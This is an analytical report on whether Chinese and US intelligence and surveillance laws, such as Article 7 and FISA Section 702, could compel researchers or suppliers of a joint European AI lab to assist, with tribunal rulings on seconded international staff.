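Article 7 covers Chinese citizens, not people of Chinese descent who hold another nationality. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes well beyond the text when it describes cooperation as a requirement for "all Chinese everywhere". But citizenship is sometimes disputed. Carlsson gives the example of Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, according to the Chinese authorities, had taken back Chinese citizenship. China does not recognize dual nationality, so its officials may treat a researcher with a new European passport as only a Chinese citizen.

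The law applies more narrowly to organizations. Carlsson concludes that it covers foreign companies established in China but not their parent companies abroad. A European lab without a Chinese branch would therefore have no duty to assist the intelligence services, even if several of its researchers did.

### Can anyone contest a request?

Article 27 lets individuals and organizations report intelligence services that exceed or abuse their powers, and whoever accepts the complaint must investigate and report the result. There is no procedure for suspending a request in the meantime. Tanner contrasted this with the United States, where companies have sued over intelligence demands and the secrecy orders attached to them. When Yang asked a partner at a Chinese law firm what would happen if Huawei refused, the partner replied that "China does not have such a litigation path".

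Penalties are easier to challenge than requests. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, a person fined or detained by state security can ask for an administrative review within 60 days, and can go to court within 15 days of receiving the review decision. The National Intelligence Law has no equivalent article, although general administrative law may offer a similar route. Either way, the researcher would have to refuse the request and be punished before challenging the penalty in a Chinese court, under rules that may keep the evidence secret.

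### State employees and Party members

A secondee from a Chinese institute has heavier duties than a Chinese citizen whom the lab hires directly. Article 8 of the 2023 counter-espionage law requires every citizen to help with counter-espionage and keep secrets about that work. The *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (LexisNexis), passed in 2015, requires all citizens, state bodies, companies and institutions to safeguard national security. It also commits China to cooperate with international organizations, but it contains no separate rules for Chinese citizens who work for them.

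The Ministry of State Security's *反间谍安全防范工作规定* (2021) also gives employers duties. It makes each organization responsible for teaching its staff about national security and mobilizing them against espionage. Organizations that state security lists as key units must also brief staff before long postings abroad, supervise them during the posting and interview them on return. An institute with advanced AI research could well be on the list. Its secondee would then be interviewed routinely on return, even if no officer had made a special request. The interview's purpose is defensive, but questions about whether anyone at the lab tried to recruit the secondee can easily lead to questions about what people there were working on.

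The Civil Servant Law requires officials to carry out their superiors' lawful orders. Officials who think an order is mistaken may object, but they must obey if the superior insists, unless the order is clearly illegal. Officials who carry out a clearly illegal order are held responsible for it. A conscientious official could rely on that exception to refuse some orders, but an order to cooperate with the intelligence services would look lawful in China. Many researchers at state institutes are not civil servants in the strict sense, but they still depend on their institute for promotion and funding.

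A researcher who belongs to the Chinese Communist Party has taken a second oath, to carry out the Party's decisions, keep its secrets and be loyal to it. The non-instruction rule does not name political parties, but a party is presumably an outside authority. If a Party committee at the home institute told the researcher to cooperate with state security, the researcher could not keep both oaths. Party penalties range from a warning to expulsion, and members appeal within the Party, not to a court. Expulsion would badly damage a career in a state institute, probably more than a few days in detention would.

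### Exit bans and relatives

The government also has leverage that doesn't depend on the duty to assist. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law lets the Ministry of State Security bar a citizen from leaving China for a set period if it believes the person could harm national security, or cause major damage to national interests, once abroad. The ministry doesn't have to suspect the person of a crime. A researcher who visits family in China during a secondment could be barred from leaving and lose the job at the lab as a result.

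Chinese AI researchers have already faced travel restrictions. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that the parent company of the AI developer DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The reported worry was that people would give away Chinese secrets. The reports show that the state, and companies attentive to its wishes, treat these researchers' travel as a security matter, but neither describes an officer using a travel restriction to obtain a foreign lab's secrets.

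Family can matter even more. Carlsson notes that relatives or property in China expose a person to pressure even without Chinese citizenship, so who is legally a citizen matters less in practice. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, similarly told Yang that the territorial argument is "a red herring", since anyone who refuses the Chinese state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister". Unlike an exit ban, which at least requires an official's decision, a call to a researcher's parents from someone at their old workplace leaves no decision to appeal against.

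### How foreign authorities have read the law

Foreign governments mostly take the broad view. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned companies that China's security laws "may also compel" Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist its intelligence efforts. In the Canadian parliament, an MP told a witness that the 2017 law compels all Chinese nationals "at home and abroad" to collaborate with state agents on request (openparliament.ca). In December 2023, another MP asked whether the law matched a witness's experience at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a multilateral bank based in Beijing (openparliament.ca, 2023). The MPs' remarks are evidence only of how politicians understand the law.

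The US Supreme Court briefly addressed the subject in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. It upheld a statute that would bar TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American operations. Citing a congressional committee's report, the Court described ByteDance as subject to Chinese laws that require it to assist with intelligence work. It did not examine the disputes over the Chinese wording. The Court accepted the government's reasonable inference that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, and did not require proof that it had done so.

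In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in a case involving remote access to European users' data by staff in China. EU law allows such access only if the data keeps essentially the same protection as in Europe. TikTok's own assessment had identified Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law, that differ materially from EU standards, and the commission found that the company had not shown that its safeguards made up for the differences. A European lab would face the same problem if a researcher logged in to its personnel files while visiting Beijing.

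### Documented use

Both rulings rest on what the laws would allow. There is less public evidence of what officials have done, and most of it concerns other laws or earlier years. In 2005, 12 years before the intelligence law existed, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo handed over information about his emails. Chinese security officers have travelled to the United States to harass followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, according to Yang. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023) reports that in 2023 the authorities raided the due diligence firm Mintz Group and questioned staff at the consultancy Bain. Carlsson reports that several foreign professionals have been detained in China since the counter-espionage law took effect. In these cases, the authorities either suspected the people or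 companies involved or wanted information from them within China.

There seems to be no published case of China punishing a citizen under Article 28 for refusing, while abroad, to spy on an employer. This is only weak evidence that such punishment doesn't happen, because a researcher who was punished for refusing would have good reason to keep quiet. One who agreed to spy would have even more reason to stay silent.

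## What can the United States require of American staff and of the lab's suppliers?

The United States has no general law requiring its citizens to help the intelligence services. It can compel only particular parties, mainly companies that carry or store communications and witnesses summoned by a court. An American researcher at a joint AI lab who turned down an informal request from an intelligence officer would therefore commit no offence. Refusing is harder for federal employees on loan to the lab, because their home agency still employs them. The government may not need to ask staff at all, since it can get much of a lab's data from an American cloud company or through its own surveillance.

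### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad by requiring American companies to help. Under the rest of FISA, the government normally has to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes that requirement. As the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains, two senior officials submit a certification to the court, along with their procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collect. If the court approves the certification, the government can choose targets itself for up to a year and send directives to "electronic communication service providers", which must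 assist in secret.

The government had an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Section 702 does not allow it to target anyone in the United States or a "United States person" (a term that includes citizens and permanent residents) anywhere, so an American researcher in Luxembourg is not a lawful target. The government could target a Finnish colleague, however, and would then collect the American's messages to that colleague.

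Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, describes the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. The legal test is wider and covers information about a foreign power that relates to American national security or foreign affairs. Unpublished research at a lab that several governments control would probably meet it.

### Could the lab or its suppliers count as a provider?

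Until April 2024, the definition of a provider in the U.S. Code covered telecoms carriers, email and messaging services, public cloud services and other communication services with access to people's messages. Congress then added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted businesses and buildings that serve mainly as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. An office landlord or a firm that repairs servers could fit the new wording.

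The change was meant to reverse a surveillance court ruling that data centres for cloud computing were not providers, according to a New York Times report cited by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group. The administration chose broad language because the type of company in that ruling was classified. Goitein (2026), who works at the center, told Congress in January that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new category only for the type of company in the ruling, but a later administration could drop the promise. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* describes an amendment to write a limit into law. The broad definition was still in the code when the government printed it in April 2026.

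An American cloud host would count under either version of the definition, because it offers storage or processing "to the public", which is how the U.S. Code defines a remote computing service. An operator that only rents out floor space, power and cooling probably did not count before 2024 and probably does now, because its staff have access to the machines. The company must also be within reach of American courts, so the law could not in practice be enforced against a Luxembourg operator with no American parent, office or customers.

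The lab itself is the hardest case, because it is debatable whether a research body is a "service provider" at all. The lab doesn't sell storage to the public, but it probably runs email or chat for its staff, and it certainly has access to equipment that stores messages. It would look much more like a provider if it let outsiders use its models over the internet or let universities run jobs on its computers.

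The definition also includes a provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents, so its wording would allow the government to address a directive to an American system administrator at a lab that counted as a provider. There seems to be no public example of this. The directive could demand only help with collecting foreign targets' communications, which makes it a poor tool for forcing somebody to copy model weights from an isolated research cluster.

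Weights in an American cloud account are more exposed. Apple's transparency report, according to anoni.net, lists stored photos, email and device backups among the content that a FISA order can require. Such an order could presumably require a cloud provider to hand over the weights too. If the lab encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key, the provider can hand over only data it cannot read.

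### Has Congress renewed Section 702?

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 and Congress had not renewed it by early December, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives last until their own expiry dates, and that the surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March. Collection can therefore run until 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must obey the directives they have received, and they keep their protection from customers' lawsuits. They can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey an order to comply.

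Supporters want to renew the section before the new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). A coalition of 27 groups also objected to using the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). On 4 December, anoni.net still described the section as lapsed and the outcome as unsettled.

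EFAI expects to start operations in the second quarter of 2027. Unless Congress acts, Section 702 collection will have ended by then, and the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose communications it wants from an American provider. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The warrant requirement that critics want would give most of the lab's staff little protection, because it applies to searches for Americans' communications in data the government already holds.

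### Orders, letters and subpoenas

Several other powers do not depend on Section 702. They differ in whom they bind and in whether the recipient may talk about them.

| Power | Who must comply | Secrecy | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual FISA order | A carrier, landlord, custodian or other person whom the order specifies | The recipient must protect the operation's secrecy | No special petition for the recipient, who could contest enforcement |
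| National security letter | Communications companies, banks and credit agencies | The FBI can impose a gag, but the recipient may consult a lawyer | Federal district court, against the letter or the gag |
| Criminal warrant or order for stored data, under the CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | A court can forbid the company to tell its customer | Motion to quash or modify |
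| Grand jury subpoena | Any person or company within the court's reach | Witnesses may normally speak about it | Motion to quash, or a claim of privilege |

Individual FISA orders come closest to conscripting a particular employee. Under the statutory text reproduced by FindLaw, an order for electronic surveillance can require a "specified person" to provide information, facilities or technical assistance. The U.S. Code has a similar clause for physical searches, in which officers may copy property as well as seize it. If the lab kept a server in Virginia, the court could approve a secret search and order the American who looks after the machine to help. The government would first have to show that the lab was probably a foreign power or its agent, which should be easy because FISA's definition of a foreign power includes bodies that foreign governments openly direct and control.

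The Attorney General can authorize a search without a court order, for up to a year, if such a body has open and exclusive control of the property and the search is unlikely to involve an American's property. The relevant section of the U.S. Code also lets the Attorney General direct a custodian to assist. Under that section, the court can approve searches only within the United States, so it could not approve a search of a server in Luxembourg.

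National security letters yield much less. The FBI issues them without a judge's approval, and a communications company must provide records such as a customer's name, length of service and billing data. It does not have to provide the contents of messages. If the company objects to being barred from disclosing the letter, the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the restriction.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is a criminal-justice law, although people often describe it as an intelligence power. It requires a company subject to US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever it stores the data, so a valid warrant covers data that an American company keeps in Frankfurt. The act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law applies only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and the foreign country has an agreement with Washington of the kind that Britain and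 Australia have signed. In other cases, a company can still ask the court to weigh the foreign law.

A grand jury subpoena is the demand most likely to reach a researcher in person. Grand juries investigate crimes, and prosecutors may not use them simply to gather intelligence. But an investigation into smuggled chips, for example, could lead to questions about a lab's computers. A separate statute allows a federal court to summon an American citizen or resident from abroad when the interests of justice require it, and to fine those who refuse up to $100,000. The witness could normally take the subpoena straight to the lab's lawyers, while a Chinese colleague who received a secret request might not dare to do so.

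The Defense Production Act also lets the President demand information for purposes connected with national defence and industry. According to the text on govinfo, a district court can enforce a subpoena under the act against anyone who lives or does business in its district, and can punish disobedience as contempt. President Biden relied on the act in a 2023 order that made AI developers report large training runs and their measures for protecting model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the act could support a similar one.

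### Detail or transfer?

American law has two main ways of sending a federal employee to an international organization, the detail and the transfer. The U.S. Code defines a detail as an "assignment or loan" without a change of position. The agency keeps paying the employee, although the organization may reimburse it. In a transfer, the employee leaves the agency with its consent, joins the organization and has a right to return. A detail is therefore close to what the first section called a loan, and a transfer is close to a secondment.

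Transferred employees have a fairly strong right to return. Under the eCFR's *Detail and Transfer of Federal Employees to International Organizations*, an employee who applies within 90 days of leaving the organization must get their old job or an equivalent one within 30 days of applying. The agency must set their pay at the level they would have reached by staying. If the agency fails to re-employ them, they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal body that hears employment disputes.

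This right covers people who leave the organization "without cause" during the agreed term. A researcher whom the lab dismissed for copying weights might well lose it, while one who refused a U.S. government request and completed the assignment would keep it. Promotion is less secure, because the agency must consider absent employees for every promotion they would have been considered for at home but doesn't have to choose them. A manager who resents a refusal can easily find another reason to prefer someone else.

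The statute and the regulations neither allow nor forbid an agency to order a detailed employee to send it reports. Because the employee still holds the federal post, the agency would probably argue that it keeps its ordinary authority, including the power to ask for reports and to discipline someone who refuses to write them. It has a much weaker claim over a transferred employee, who no longer works for it.

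A detailed employee would have one promising defence. Federal whistleblower law protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. If the United States had joined the lab through a treaty with a non-instruction rule, the employee could argue that an order to report on the lab's work would break that treaty. One of the lab's internal staff rules would be a weaker basis, because the agency could deny that it was a "rule" under the statute. No published decision appears to settle the point.

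None of this would currently help an American at EFAI. The detail and transfer statutes apply to public international organizations in which the United States participates, and the United States isn't among EFAI's founders. A federal scientist who wanted to work there would probably have to resign or find an arrangement under some other law. Resigning would end both the agency's authority over the scientist and the scientist's right to return.

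### What security clearances add

A researcher who keeps a US security clearance must keep reporting to the government whatever the employment arrangement. The main rules are in Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017. Clearance holders must report unofficial foreign travel, contact with foreign intelligence services and close, continuing relationships with foreigners. Holders of top secret clearances must also report foreign bank accounts, which anyone living abroad is likely to need, and any foreigner who shares their home for more than 30 days, such as a French colleague.

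Most of these reports concern the researcher's private life, and the directive does not require accounts of the employer's research. But they still put colleagues' names in a government file, and an investigator can ask follow-up questions. Clearance holders must also report certain conduct by other clearance holders, including unexplained wealth and heavy debt, which comes uncomfortably close to requiring them to inform on American colleagues.

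A researcher who fails to report can lose the clearance and, in some fields, the career that depends on it. The decision is hard to challenge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a clearance decision, and courts have generally been reluctant to do so since.

### Surveillance without a staff member's help

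US agencies conduct much of their surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333, a presidential directive from 1981. The order does not authorize the government to compel private companies to disclose data (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020). It does not compel individuals to help either, so an officer who cited it to an American researcher would only be making a request. But agencies can intercept signals or break into systems abroad without anyone's cooperation.

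A later executive order (Federal Register, 2022) limits signals intelligence to a list of legitimate aims. The President can add aims, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security. The order bans collecting trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, but allows collecting them to protect national security. Officials who regard advanced AI as a security matter could easily justify collecting a lab's research on that ground.

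Journalists have published considerable evidence of American surveillance of international organizations:

- In March 2003 the Observer printed a memo in which a National Security Agency (NSA) official asked for British help in monitoring UN Security Council delegations before the expected vote on Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British agency GCHQ, had leaked it.
- In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Iranian diplomats.
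- A 2009 State Department cable, which WikiLeaks released a year later, asked American diplomats to collect UN officials' credit card numbers, frequent-flyer numbers and details of their communications systems.
- In August 2013 Der Spiegel reported from Edward Snowden's documents that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's video conferences. The number of UN communications it decrypted rose from 12 to 458 in about three weeks.

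After the 2013 report, the UN said Washington had assured it that UN communications were not being monitored and would not be. The assurance did not cover past monitoring. The first case concerned national delegations, so it is weaker evidence about international staff than the other three, which involved the organizations' own officials or systems.

The government did not need to give orders to an American on the organization's staff in any of these cases. But American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to place eavesdropping equipment and listen to the Iraqi military. Governments had lent many of the inspectors to the UN, and the operation damaged the inspectors' claim to independence. The operation is probably the closest American precedent for a joint AI lab whose members send their own experts, though it offers no evidence that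 anyone compelled an unwilling inspector.

### How does this compare with China?

| Point | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to assist | Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law covers all citizens and organizations | None, although specific statutes compel particular people and companies |
| Judicial review | No procedure to suspend a request; limited review of some penalties | Judges approve many demands beforehand, and recipients can contest most of them |
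| Penalties | Workplace discipline or up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, and prosecution if it is a crime | Contempt fines, and up to 18 months' confinement for a witness who defies a grand jury |
| Reach abroad | Citizens everywhere, on the most natural reading | Citizens by court summons, and data that US companies control |
| Documented use | No known punishment of a citizen abroad for refusing to spy on an employer | Repeated surveillance of international organizations, but no known order forcing their staff to help |

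The American system gives a researcher more protection than the Chinese one. An American researcher can refuse an intelligence officer's request until the officer returns with a court order, consult a lawyer and in most cases argue before a judge. In 2008 Yahoo went to court to challenge directives issued under the law that preceded Section 702. It lost, and the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, but it got a hearing and a reasoned judgement, which the court later published in part. A Chinese researcher has no comparable procedure and has a duty that applies before any officer has identified a legal basis for the particular request. The formal penalties are a poor measure of this difference. Confinement for contempt in the United States can last much longer than China's 15 days, but it requires a court order, and a witness can usually end it by testifying.

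American courts are a weaker safeguard in intelligence matters than in ordinary cases. The surveillance court usually hears only the government, many of its opinions stay classified for months or years, and the type of company behind the 2024 definition remains secret. Under the All Writs Act of 1789, an ordinary federal court can order third parties to help carry out a warrant. The FBI tried to use the act in 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, but dropped the case after finding another way in. So even without a general duty to assist, an American may sometimes be compelled to do more than hand over existing records.

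The United States also poses a problem for a joint lab. Many of the protections in its surveillance law belong to Americans, and a Finnish or Polish researcher has few of them. Washington has also pressed international staff in other ways, from the loyalty investigations of the 1950s to its recent sanctions on the International Criminal Court. There is more public evidence of American spying on international organizations than of China using its intelligence law against their staff, partly because American leaks and press reports have exposed more. If a lab screened its Chinese researchers carefully but stored its email, backups and unreleased models with an American cloud company that held the encryption keys, it would leave open one of the easiest ways for a government to obtain them.

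## How have tribunals treated staff on secondment?

Tribunals treat a secondment as an agreement among the lending employer, the receiving organization and the employee. Their rulings protect a secondee fairly well until the agreed term ends, but leave the home state a large say in any extension. If a researcher at a joint AI lab refused a demand from the home state, the lab could keep employing the researcher for the rest of the term. The home state could then refuse to extend the secondment, and none of the main rulings requires it to give a reason.

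### Who has to agree?

The UN Administrative Tribunal set out the basic structure of secondment in 1964 in Higgins, which concerned an employee lent by one international organization to another. The tribunal held that the two organizations could not change the terms of the secondment at their sole discretion, according to a summary in a United Nations yearbook. The employee was also a party, so an agreement between the organizations was not enough to change the terms.

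In the pleadings for a later International Court of Justice case, *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*, the US government called secondment a "symmetrical trilateral agreement" with three sets of reciprocal obligations.

| Decision | Home employer | Receiving organization | Secondee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the secondment | Must agree | Must agree | Must agree |
| Change its terms | Must agree | Must agree | Must agree |
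| Extend it | Must agree | Must agree | Must agree |
| End it early | Only as the agreement allows | Only as the contract and staff rules allow | May resign |
| Offer a direct job afterwards | No legal veto, on the view the UN took in 1984 | Decides | Must accept |

Although the three formally have equal power over an extension, in practice a researcher who wants to stay needs the home state's consent, and the home state can ask for something in return.

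### When can an organization rely on a secondment?

According to a United Nations summary, the staff member in Levcik (1974) challenged the UN's refusal to renew a fixed-term appointment. The tribunal said that for a secondment to be valid, the responsible authorities must set out its conditions in writing, especially its length, and the person's real situation must match the documents. Unless all the parties have agreed to a secondment, Article 100 forbids the Secretary-General from using a government's decision to justify his own decision about someone's job.

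This helps people whom a lab hires directly. A government may tell the lab that it regards a researcher as its own, but unless the paperwork shows a secondment, the government's opinion has no legal weight in the lab's decision on the contract.

Rosescu, a Romanian, worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which refused to extend his appointment because Romania objected. The ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff cases from many international organizations, ruled against the agency in 1980. It accepted that the agency's head could consult a government, particularly about one of its own officials. But it held that the head then had to decide in the agency's interest alone, and that wanting good relations with a member state was not a good enough reason to do what that state wanted.

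Rosescu's case shows how such pressure usually works. The agency denied him the extension because Romania objected, so Romania did not need to order him to do anything. His case would have been much harder to prove if the agency had given a plausible reason of its own, such as a change in its staffing needs.

### Yakimetz and the order to train a replacement

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet physicist, worked for the UN as a translator from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977. His case is the fullest public record of a secondee in conflict with a home state. Both he and the Secretary-General cited Higgins, Levcik and Rosescu in their arguments, according to the dossier the UN sent to the International Court of Justice.

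Vladimir Yakimetz's UN paperwork was inconsistent from the start about whether he was on secondment. The UN's offer in November 1977 described a five-year appointment "on secondment from the USSR Government". The letter of appointment he then signed didn't mention secondment and listed "None" under "Special Conditions", according to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987). On his UN application forms, he had twice answered "No" when asked whether he had ever been a permanent civil servant of his government.

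In 1981 Yakimetz moved to an office that planned the UN's programmes and budgets. His supervisor, Peter Hansen, wanted to keep him for two more years, but the Soviet mission said that for technical reasons it was easier to propose one year at a time. In October 1982 the UN asked the mission to help secure its government's consent, and the mission agreed three weeks later, according to the Secretary-General's statement to the International Court of Justice. Yakimetz signed the new letter of appointment without comment; it ran to 26 December 1983 and did state that he was on secondment.

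By Yakimetz's own account, the mission told him at about this time that it had agreed only to keep the post for a Russian. He was to leave by the middle of 1983 and persuade Hansen to accept a substitute. In January 1983 the mission told him to take leave in Moscow the next month to help prepare the replacement it had already chosen. Hansen, who knew nothing of the plan, refused the leave because the office was too busy. Yakimetz then heard from a Russian colleague that the Soviet authorities also planned to replace him on the UN's internal promotion committee, and he feared that he would not be allowed to come back if he went to Moscow.

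These instructions concerned who would do a UN job and when, which the Charter leaves to the Secretary-General. Yet Yakimetz received them as ordinary personnel business from the authorities that had put him forward. A home institute might similarly ask a researcher at an AI lab to return for a short visit to brief a successor. That request would be harder to recognize as an improper instruction than a demand for model weights, and complying would bring the researcher back within reach of the home state's police.

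Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States on 9 February 1983. The next day he resigned from all his Soviet posts and told the Secretary-General that he wished to go on meeting his obligations under his UN contract.

The UN kept Yakimetz on, but it also made concessions. His supervisor told him that a member state had objected to his presence in the headquarters cafeteria and a coffee shop. Within weeks, the Secretary-General put him on special leave with full pay and barred him from UN premises. Yakimetz kept working on the budget in other offices in New York, according to his statement to the International Court of Justice. The UN promoted him that June but never lifted the ban on his entering the main building.

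### Why did the UN refuse to keep him?

In 1982 the General Assembly resolved that fixed-term staff who had completed five years of good service would be given "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. Yakimetz met that condition, and in October 1983 he asked for an extension or, preferably, a career post. Hansen saw no difficulty in recommending an extension. But on 23 November the personnel department, on instructions from the Secretary-General's office, told Yakimetz that the UN would let his contract expire. Hansen found it "extraordinary" that nobody had consulted him.

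The UN's explanations did not agree with one another:

- On 21 December 1983 the head of personnel wrote that Yakimetz could expect no renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned".
- On 4 January 1984 a UN spokesman said that he could apply for any post, including his old one, and would receive every consideration.
- The same day the New York Times quoted Emilio de Olivares, a senior aide to the Secretary-General: "We didn't extend it because we can't." He said Soviet consent was essential and the Soviets had refused.
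- Before the tribunal, the Secretary-General said that nothing in the contract or in law had prevented him from giving Yakimetz another appointment.

Yakimetz argued that the UN had wronged him whether or not the Secretary-General believed he needed Soviet consent. If the Secretary-General believed it, he could not have considered Yakimetz properly for a career appointment. If he did not, the reasons his officials gave were specious. Yakimetz applied again for a UN job in January 1984 and said he never received an acknowledgement.

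The UN Administrative Tribunal ruled against him in June 1984. It found that he had been on secondment throughout his service and that extending the secondment required the consent of everyone concerned. His resignation from Soviet service could not create a new, tacit agreement between him and the UN alone. The letter of 21 December said that the Secretary-General had given "careful consideration" to the issues the staff member raised, and the tribunal inferred from this that he had been reasonably considered for a career post. However, it criticized the Secretary-General for not recording this earlier and more clearly.

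The tribunal's president, Endre Ustor, went further in a separate statement. In his view, an organization could not extend a seconded appointment or convert it to any other type without the government's consent. That would let a home state permanently keep its former secondees out of direct employment. Arnold Kean, a vice-president, dissented. He thought the writer of the December letter had wrongly assumed that because Yakimetz had no right to expect a renewal, he could not receive a career appointment either.

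### What the International Court of Justice decided

Yakimetz asked a UN review committee to take the case to the International Court of Justice. The committee asked the Court only whether the tribunal had failed to decide if a legal obstacle prevented his further employment, and whether it had made an error of law about the Charter. The Court gave its advisory opinion on 27 May 1987.

The Court was unanimous on the first point. It found the tribunal's reasoning "not entirely clear" but concluded that the tribunal had decided, by implication, that there was no absolute obstacle. The Secretary-General could have offered Yakimetz a career post but did not have to. This reading is hard to reconcile with Ustor's view. It is also the most useful part of the opinion for a secondee, because it means that a lab may hire the person directly when the secondment ends, even if the home state objects.

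On the second point the Court split eleven to three. The majority held that the tribunal could not have erred in law by accepting a belief by the Secretary-General that he needed Soviet consent, because it had not found that he believed this. Judges Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen dissented, finding that Yakimetz had not received reasonable consideration and that the tribunal erred in law by not recognizing this. According to the United Nations record of practice, the dissenters saw the outcome as a direct challenge to Article 100 and to the independence of international staff.

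The dissenters are more convincing on the facts. The December letter attributed the refusal to the terms of the secondment and did not compare Yakimetz with other candidates for a career post. De Olivares had told a newspaper that Soviet consent was essential. The majority's answer depends heavily on its limited role. It was reviewing the tribunal's legal reasoning, and it left most questions about the Secretary-General's state of mind to the tribunal.

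The Court also considered the promise states make in Article 100 not to influence staff. It held that the tribunal had no competence to rule on whether a member state had acted lawfully or properly, even if there was evidence of a breach. The Soviet Union was not a party to the case, which was between Yakimetz and the UN. A researcher could therefore challenge a lab's decision to give way to a government, but could not ask such a tribunal to condemn the government or order it to stop.

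The result was more favourable on loyalty to the home state. The Secretary-General had told the tribunal that no fixed-term staff member, seconded or not, had a contractual duty to keep up a relationship with a national government. Breaking with that government was not in itself a ground for ending the contract. The tribunal had added a caveat, citing a "widely held belief" that people who cut ties with their country no longer met the conditions for UN employment. The Court traced this belief to remarks some delegates made in 1953, which were never adopted as a resolution, and it treated the caveat as inessential to the judgement. Judge Ago went further, writing that the idea was incompatible with Article 100.

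### The Chinese language staff

Three Chinese members of the UN's language staff, Qiu, Zhou and Yao, had more success in 1990. Their government wanted them back, and the UN had treated them as secondees who could stay only if the government agreed. In Judgement No. 482 the UN Administrative Tribunal found that they had not been on genuine secondment, so the UN could not treat the government's wishes as decisive when it considered whether to keep them.

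The 1990 ruling applied Levcik's test more strictly than the tribunal had in Yakimetz. The UN relied on the word "secondment" in both cases, but in the later one the tribunal examined the underlying arrangement more closely. Rebizov (1994) again concerned the validity of a secondment, along with a staff member's right to have the UN judge an extension "solely on objective grounds", in the words of a United Nations summary.

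A Chinese researcher at a joint lab could cite the 1990 ruling if the home institute claimed a say that no proper agreement gave it. But the ruling would not help much if the agreement was genuine. If the institute employs the researcher, has signed a clear three-party agreement and is holding a post open, it has met the conditions that were missing in 1990 and can refuse an extension.

More recent cases have mostly involved moves within the UN system. In the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Tran Nguyen v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2015), a staff member contested the refusal of UNICEF, the UN children's fund, to take him back after a secondment to the World Meteorological Organization. The same tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2025/041* (2025) concerned a Nairobi-based planning officer of the UN's mission in Somalia who had once been on secondment from UNICEF and wanted a continuing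 appointment. Neither staff member was on loan from a government. There seems to be no published ruling from 2020 to 2026 on a government that recalled a secondee or blocked an extension.

### What the home state keeps

Under the rulings, the home state still controls when a secondment must end. It also controls the researcher's career at home, because an administrative tribunal can order the organization to pay compensation but can't order a national institute to promote anyone. If the institute breaks its promise to hold the researcher's post open, the researcher has to sue under national law in the home state's courts.

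Tavadian argues that, to protect the independence of the service, international staff and member states owe each other no direct duties. The organization stands between them, so a government cannot use its own courts to enforce its wishes against staff. Secondment weakens this protection because the government is also the employer to which the secondee will return. It can discipline or demote a returning researcher under ordinary employment law without mentioning the lab.

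The length of the term therefore matters a great deal. The Soviet mission preferred one-year extensions, which let it reconsider Yakimetz's future every year, and he knew it. A researcher with a single three-year term would face that decision once. Yakimetz's case also shows that the organization itself may come under pressure, since the UN protected his salary and promotion but barred him from its headquarters.

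### Serving soldiers and police officers

Some secondees remain even more firmly under national law. The UN recruits serving military and police officers for certain posts at headquarters, where they become staff members and take the oath. In reports from 2013 onward, the Secretary-General said that the laws of some countries that lend these officers could require them to keep receiving government pay or benefits, which the UN's Staff Regulations forbid staff to accept.

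The ban on honours and payments from governments is strict. In 1987 the UN's Legal Counsel advised that a staff member could not accept the French Legion of Honour before leaving the UN, even for earlier service to the government. According to the United Nations record, the regulation gave the Secretary-General "absolutely no discretion" over either, so he could not simply excuse officers whose national law kept them on their government's payroll.

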